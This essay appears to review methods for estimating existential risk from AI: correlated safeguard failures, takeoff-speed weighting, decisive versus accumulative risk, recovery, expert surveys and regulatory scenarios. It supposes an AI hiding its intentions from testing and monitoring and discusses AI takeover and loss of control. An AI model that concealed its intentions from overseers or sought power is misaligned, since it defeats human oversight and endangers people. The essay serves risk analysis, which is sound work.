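Suppose that testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards each miss a dangerous AI half the time. If the failures are independent, both miss it 25 percent of the time. But both may depend on whether the AI hides its intentions. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it does, and that each safeguard fails 90 percent of the time if it does and 10 percent if it does not. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but if the failures are otherwise independent, both fail 41 percent of the time. Treating the safeguards as fully independent would understate the risk of both failing by more than a third.

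*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a model that tracks such connections. It extends Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. In the model, an arrow leads from one disputed question to another if the answer to the first should change the probabilities of the answers to the second. The questions include whether AI will improve itself, whether progress will come in jumps, whether training will produce systems with goals of their own, and how much safety research can help. In the example above, "Does the AI hide its intentions?" would have arrows to both safeguards, so changing that answer would change the chance that both fail.

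MTAIR contributed the map and software that can take probabilities, so it has no overall estimate to compare with Carlsmith's. The model can help two people find out why they disagree. If their answers give 2 and 30 percent, they can change one answer at a time until they find the question responsible for most of the difference.

The model in *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* stops before the catastrophe itself. It ends either with AI systems gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world or with them gaining influence gradually and in many places. The modellers treat both outcomes as points of no return, after which an existential catastrophe is very likely. This keeps the model manageable but leaves out whether people could still recover.

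*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that extracts probabilistic models of this kind from written arguments. The system could make the maps much less work to produce and update, though a model extracted from a weak argument would have the same weaknesses.

### How takeoff speed affects the total

Takeoff speed can be combined with catastrophic risk in a weighted sum. The analyst multiplies the chance of each speed by the chance of catastrophe at that speed and adds the results. The numbers here are invented:

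| Takeoff | Chance of this speed | Risk of catastrophe at this speed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 percent | 20 percent | 6 percent |
| Medium | 50 percent | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| Slow | 20 percent | 3 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Total | 100 percent | | 9.6 percent |

Suppose new evidence raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 60 percent and lowers the chances of the other two scenarios to 30 and 10 percent. The contributions become 12, 1.8 and 0.3 percent. The total risk rises by almost half, to 14.1 percent, even though the evidence has changed only how fast the takeoff is likely to be.

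That result depends on the 20 percent risk assigned to a fast takeoff. If that risk were 6 percent, as for a medium takeoff, the same evidence would raise the total only from 5.4 to 5.7 percent. Simulations of takeoff can help estimate how likely each speed is, but they don't estimate how dangerous each speed is. The likelihood ratings in the Kilian survey can't help estimate the probability of each speed because they add up to more than 1.

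An analyst who assigns a higher risk to a fast takeoff has to explain what speed changes. Suppose an AI has a 25 percent chance of having dangerous goals, whatever the speed of takeoff. A 20 percent risk of catastrophe in a fast takeoff then means that people fail to correct the problem in 80 percent of the cases where it arises. The corresponding failure rates for medium and slow takeoffs are 24 and 12 percent. The analyst therefore has to show why correction would fail more than three times as often in a fast takeoff as in a medium one.

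There are good reasons to expect the risk to differ between fast and slow takeoffs. Barrett and Baum note that people can adjust an AI's goals during takeoff only if it is slow enough for them to intervene. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning incidents before any really damaging failure, but these help only if there is time to respond. If developers need six months to find and fix a dangerous tendency, they can finish before the next model when models arrive yearly, but five or six more will have appeared by then if models arrive monthly. Developers could measure how long such fixes take now, which would be better evidence for the 20 percent than another opinion about catastrophe. However, a slow takeoff also means more years of exposure, so the analyst has to measure risk over the whole transition rather than per year.

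### One abrupt event or many smaller harms

Carlsmith's chain and Barrett and Baum's tree both describe AI systems taking power from people. Kasirzadeh calls the usual version of this risk decisive, meaning that one abrupt event causes extinction or permanent decline. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, the slow build-up of smaller harms.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that each do limited harm |
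| Spread | Quickly, through nearly every part of society | Through particular sectors, whose problems then make each other worse |
| Course | Abrupt, with little chance of correction | Gradual weakening, then collapse after a shock |
| Oversight Kasirzadeh recommends | Central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring | Many bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find |

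Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices have become easy targets for hackers, and surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts official instructions. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

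A fault tree handles this kind of risk badly because the same event becomes more dangerous over time. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a major attack on power grids. One such attack in a thousand might lead to permanent collapse in a healthy society, compared with one in twenty in a badly weakened society. As society weakens, the yearly risk of collapse rises fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.25 percent, even though attacks are no more frequent. A tree that gave each attack a fixed chance of causing collapse would miss this increase.

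Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but it gives little reason to expect permanent damage, since most of those economies recovered within a few years.

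In his August 2026 paper, Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario, like gradual disempowerment, leaves out the reactions that would slow the decline. He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The expectation of superintelligence could likewise cause upheaval before any such system exists, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. He imagines a political bloc of people whose income depends on AI and an opposing bloc of people who have lost work or independence because of it.

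Jedlička's criticism needs qualifying, because people do resist in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But their protests only add to the disorder, and resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance, so Jedlička is right that nothing in the scenario pushes society back towards stability. Adding social conflict would not necessarily lower the estimate, however. Organised opposition could stop the decline early, or a struggle between the two blocs could be the shock that causes the collapse. Jedlička does not estimate which is more likely.

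### Counting recovery separately

Because a catastrophe is existential only if the loss is permanent, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October, separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering. They count three kinds of permanent loss: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their formula amounts to this:

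existential risk = chance of catastrophe × chance of permanent loss after it + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

The last term covers gradual disempowerment, which may never involve a catastrophe. With invented figures of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a 20 percent chance of permanent loss after one, and a 1 percent chance of permanent loss without one, the total chance of permanent loss is (10% × 20%) + 1% = 3%.

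Keeping the terms separate also prevents a mistake in judging safety measures. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, 8 contain a catastrophe from which humanity recovers and 2 contain one from which it does not. A new safeguard prevents 6 of the first kind and 1 of the second. This halves the overall chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, from 2 to 1 percent, but it also lowers the chance of recovering if a catastrophe occurs, from 80 to 67 percent. Someone who looked only at the chance of recovery could wrongly conclude that the safeguard had made things worse.

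Sienicki and Sienicki examine a sequence of barriers that would have to fail, including technical alignment, testing, containment, governance, intervention and recovery. They warn that several can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure, information or institutions, so the number of barriers is less informative than what they depend on. They also insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For example, studies of power grids show that failures can spread between networks, but not that humanity could never recover from them.

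The analysis deliberately gives no estimate of the probability of extinction. That is consistent with the evidence it reviews, but it limits the help the analysis can give a government that can afford only one of two safeguards. Even a rough range for each barrier would help with that choice.

### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Surveys collect people's estimates directly, without working through the chain. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, received responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked about 300 of them to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent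 gave it about even odds, and 47 percent thought it unlikely.

On extreme outcomes, the survey gave different respondents different versions of the question:

| What AI would cause: extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Through future AI advances | 5 percent | 16 percent |
| Through future AI advances, within 100 years | 5 percent | 14 percent |
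| Through human inability to control advanced AI | 10 percent | 19 percent |

The last question covers only some of the ways in which AI advances could cause such an outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the first. Yet its median answer was twice as high. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome seem more likely by making a particular story easier to imagine, as extra detail tends to do. The estimate also depends on which average is used. In the first row, a minority of very high answers raises the mean to about three times the median, so people can accurately quote either a high or a low figure from the same survey.

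Forecasting tournaments give lower figures. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, to debate long-term risks for several months. The median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups. The AI Impacts questions also included disempowerment, which accounts for part of the difference between the two studies.

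The institute also tested the format of the question on members of the public. They typically put the chance of extinction at a few percent when asked for a percentage, but at less than one in a million when asked for odds in the form "1 in X" with examples of other rare events. Many people have no settled number in mind, so their answers depend on the scale they are given. Surveys are better evidence of widespread concern about extreme outcomes among AI researchers than of the size of the risk.

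### Missing pathways and missing cases

All these estimates omit some risks. Carlsmith describes his as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for this. He also excludes disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* covers some of these, examining existential risks that come from human decisions rather than from AI acting on its own. It identifies AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks as the main near-term dangers.

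Leaving out a pathway can distort an estimate as much as misjudging one that is included. Suppose the risk is 5 percent from AI takeover, 3 percent from misuse and 2 percent from gradual decline. If the three are independent, the total is 9.7 percent, and an estimate of takeover alone covers about half of it. Accounting for missing pathways raises the estimate, while accounting for long chains of events lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

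Narayanan and Kapoor object that there are also no past cases to check the result against. If a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them, but after an extinction nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Nuclear engineers have a similar difficulty with very rare accidents, but they can estimate the probabilities in the lower branches of a fault tree from failure records for pumps and valves, while the records for AI safeguards are much less extensive.

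Forecasters can still be scored on the earlier steps. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, and the superforecasters, who thought extinction less likely, were further off. This is only a modest reason to give less weight to their low estimate of extinction risk, because someone can misjudge the pace of AI and still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

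For most decisions, the estimates for individual steps are more useful than the total. A government can do more with the claim that dangerous systems will look attractive to deploy 40 percent of the time than with a total of 5 percent, because better testing would lower the 40 percent figure and later evidence could show that it was wrong.

### Official uses of risk scenarios

Official assessments mostly use scenarios without estimating the probability of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where it acknowledges high uncertainty. In its scenarios to 2030, progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

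Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify from their most advanced models. Loss of control over AI is one of the risks they always have to consider. They then use the scenarios to model how the harm could come about, and estimate how likely and how severe it would be. A fault tree follows the same order, from a story to its causes to a judgement of risk.

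The code lets companies express that judgement in numbers or in words. Words avoid false precision where there is little data, but they make estimates hard to compare. Two companies could both describe a risk as low when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000.
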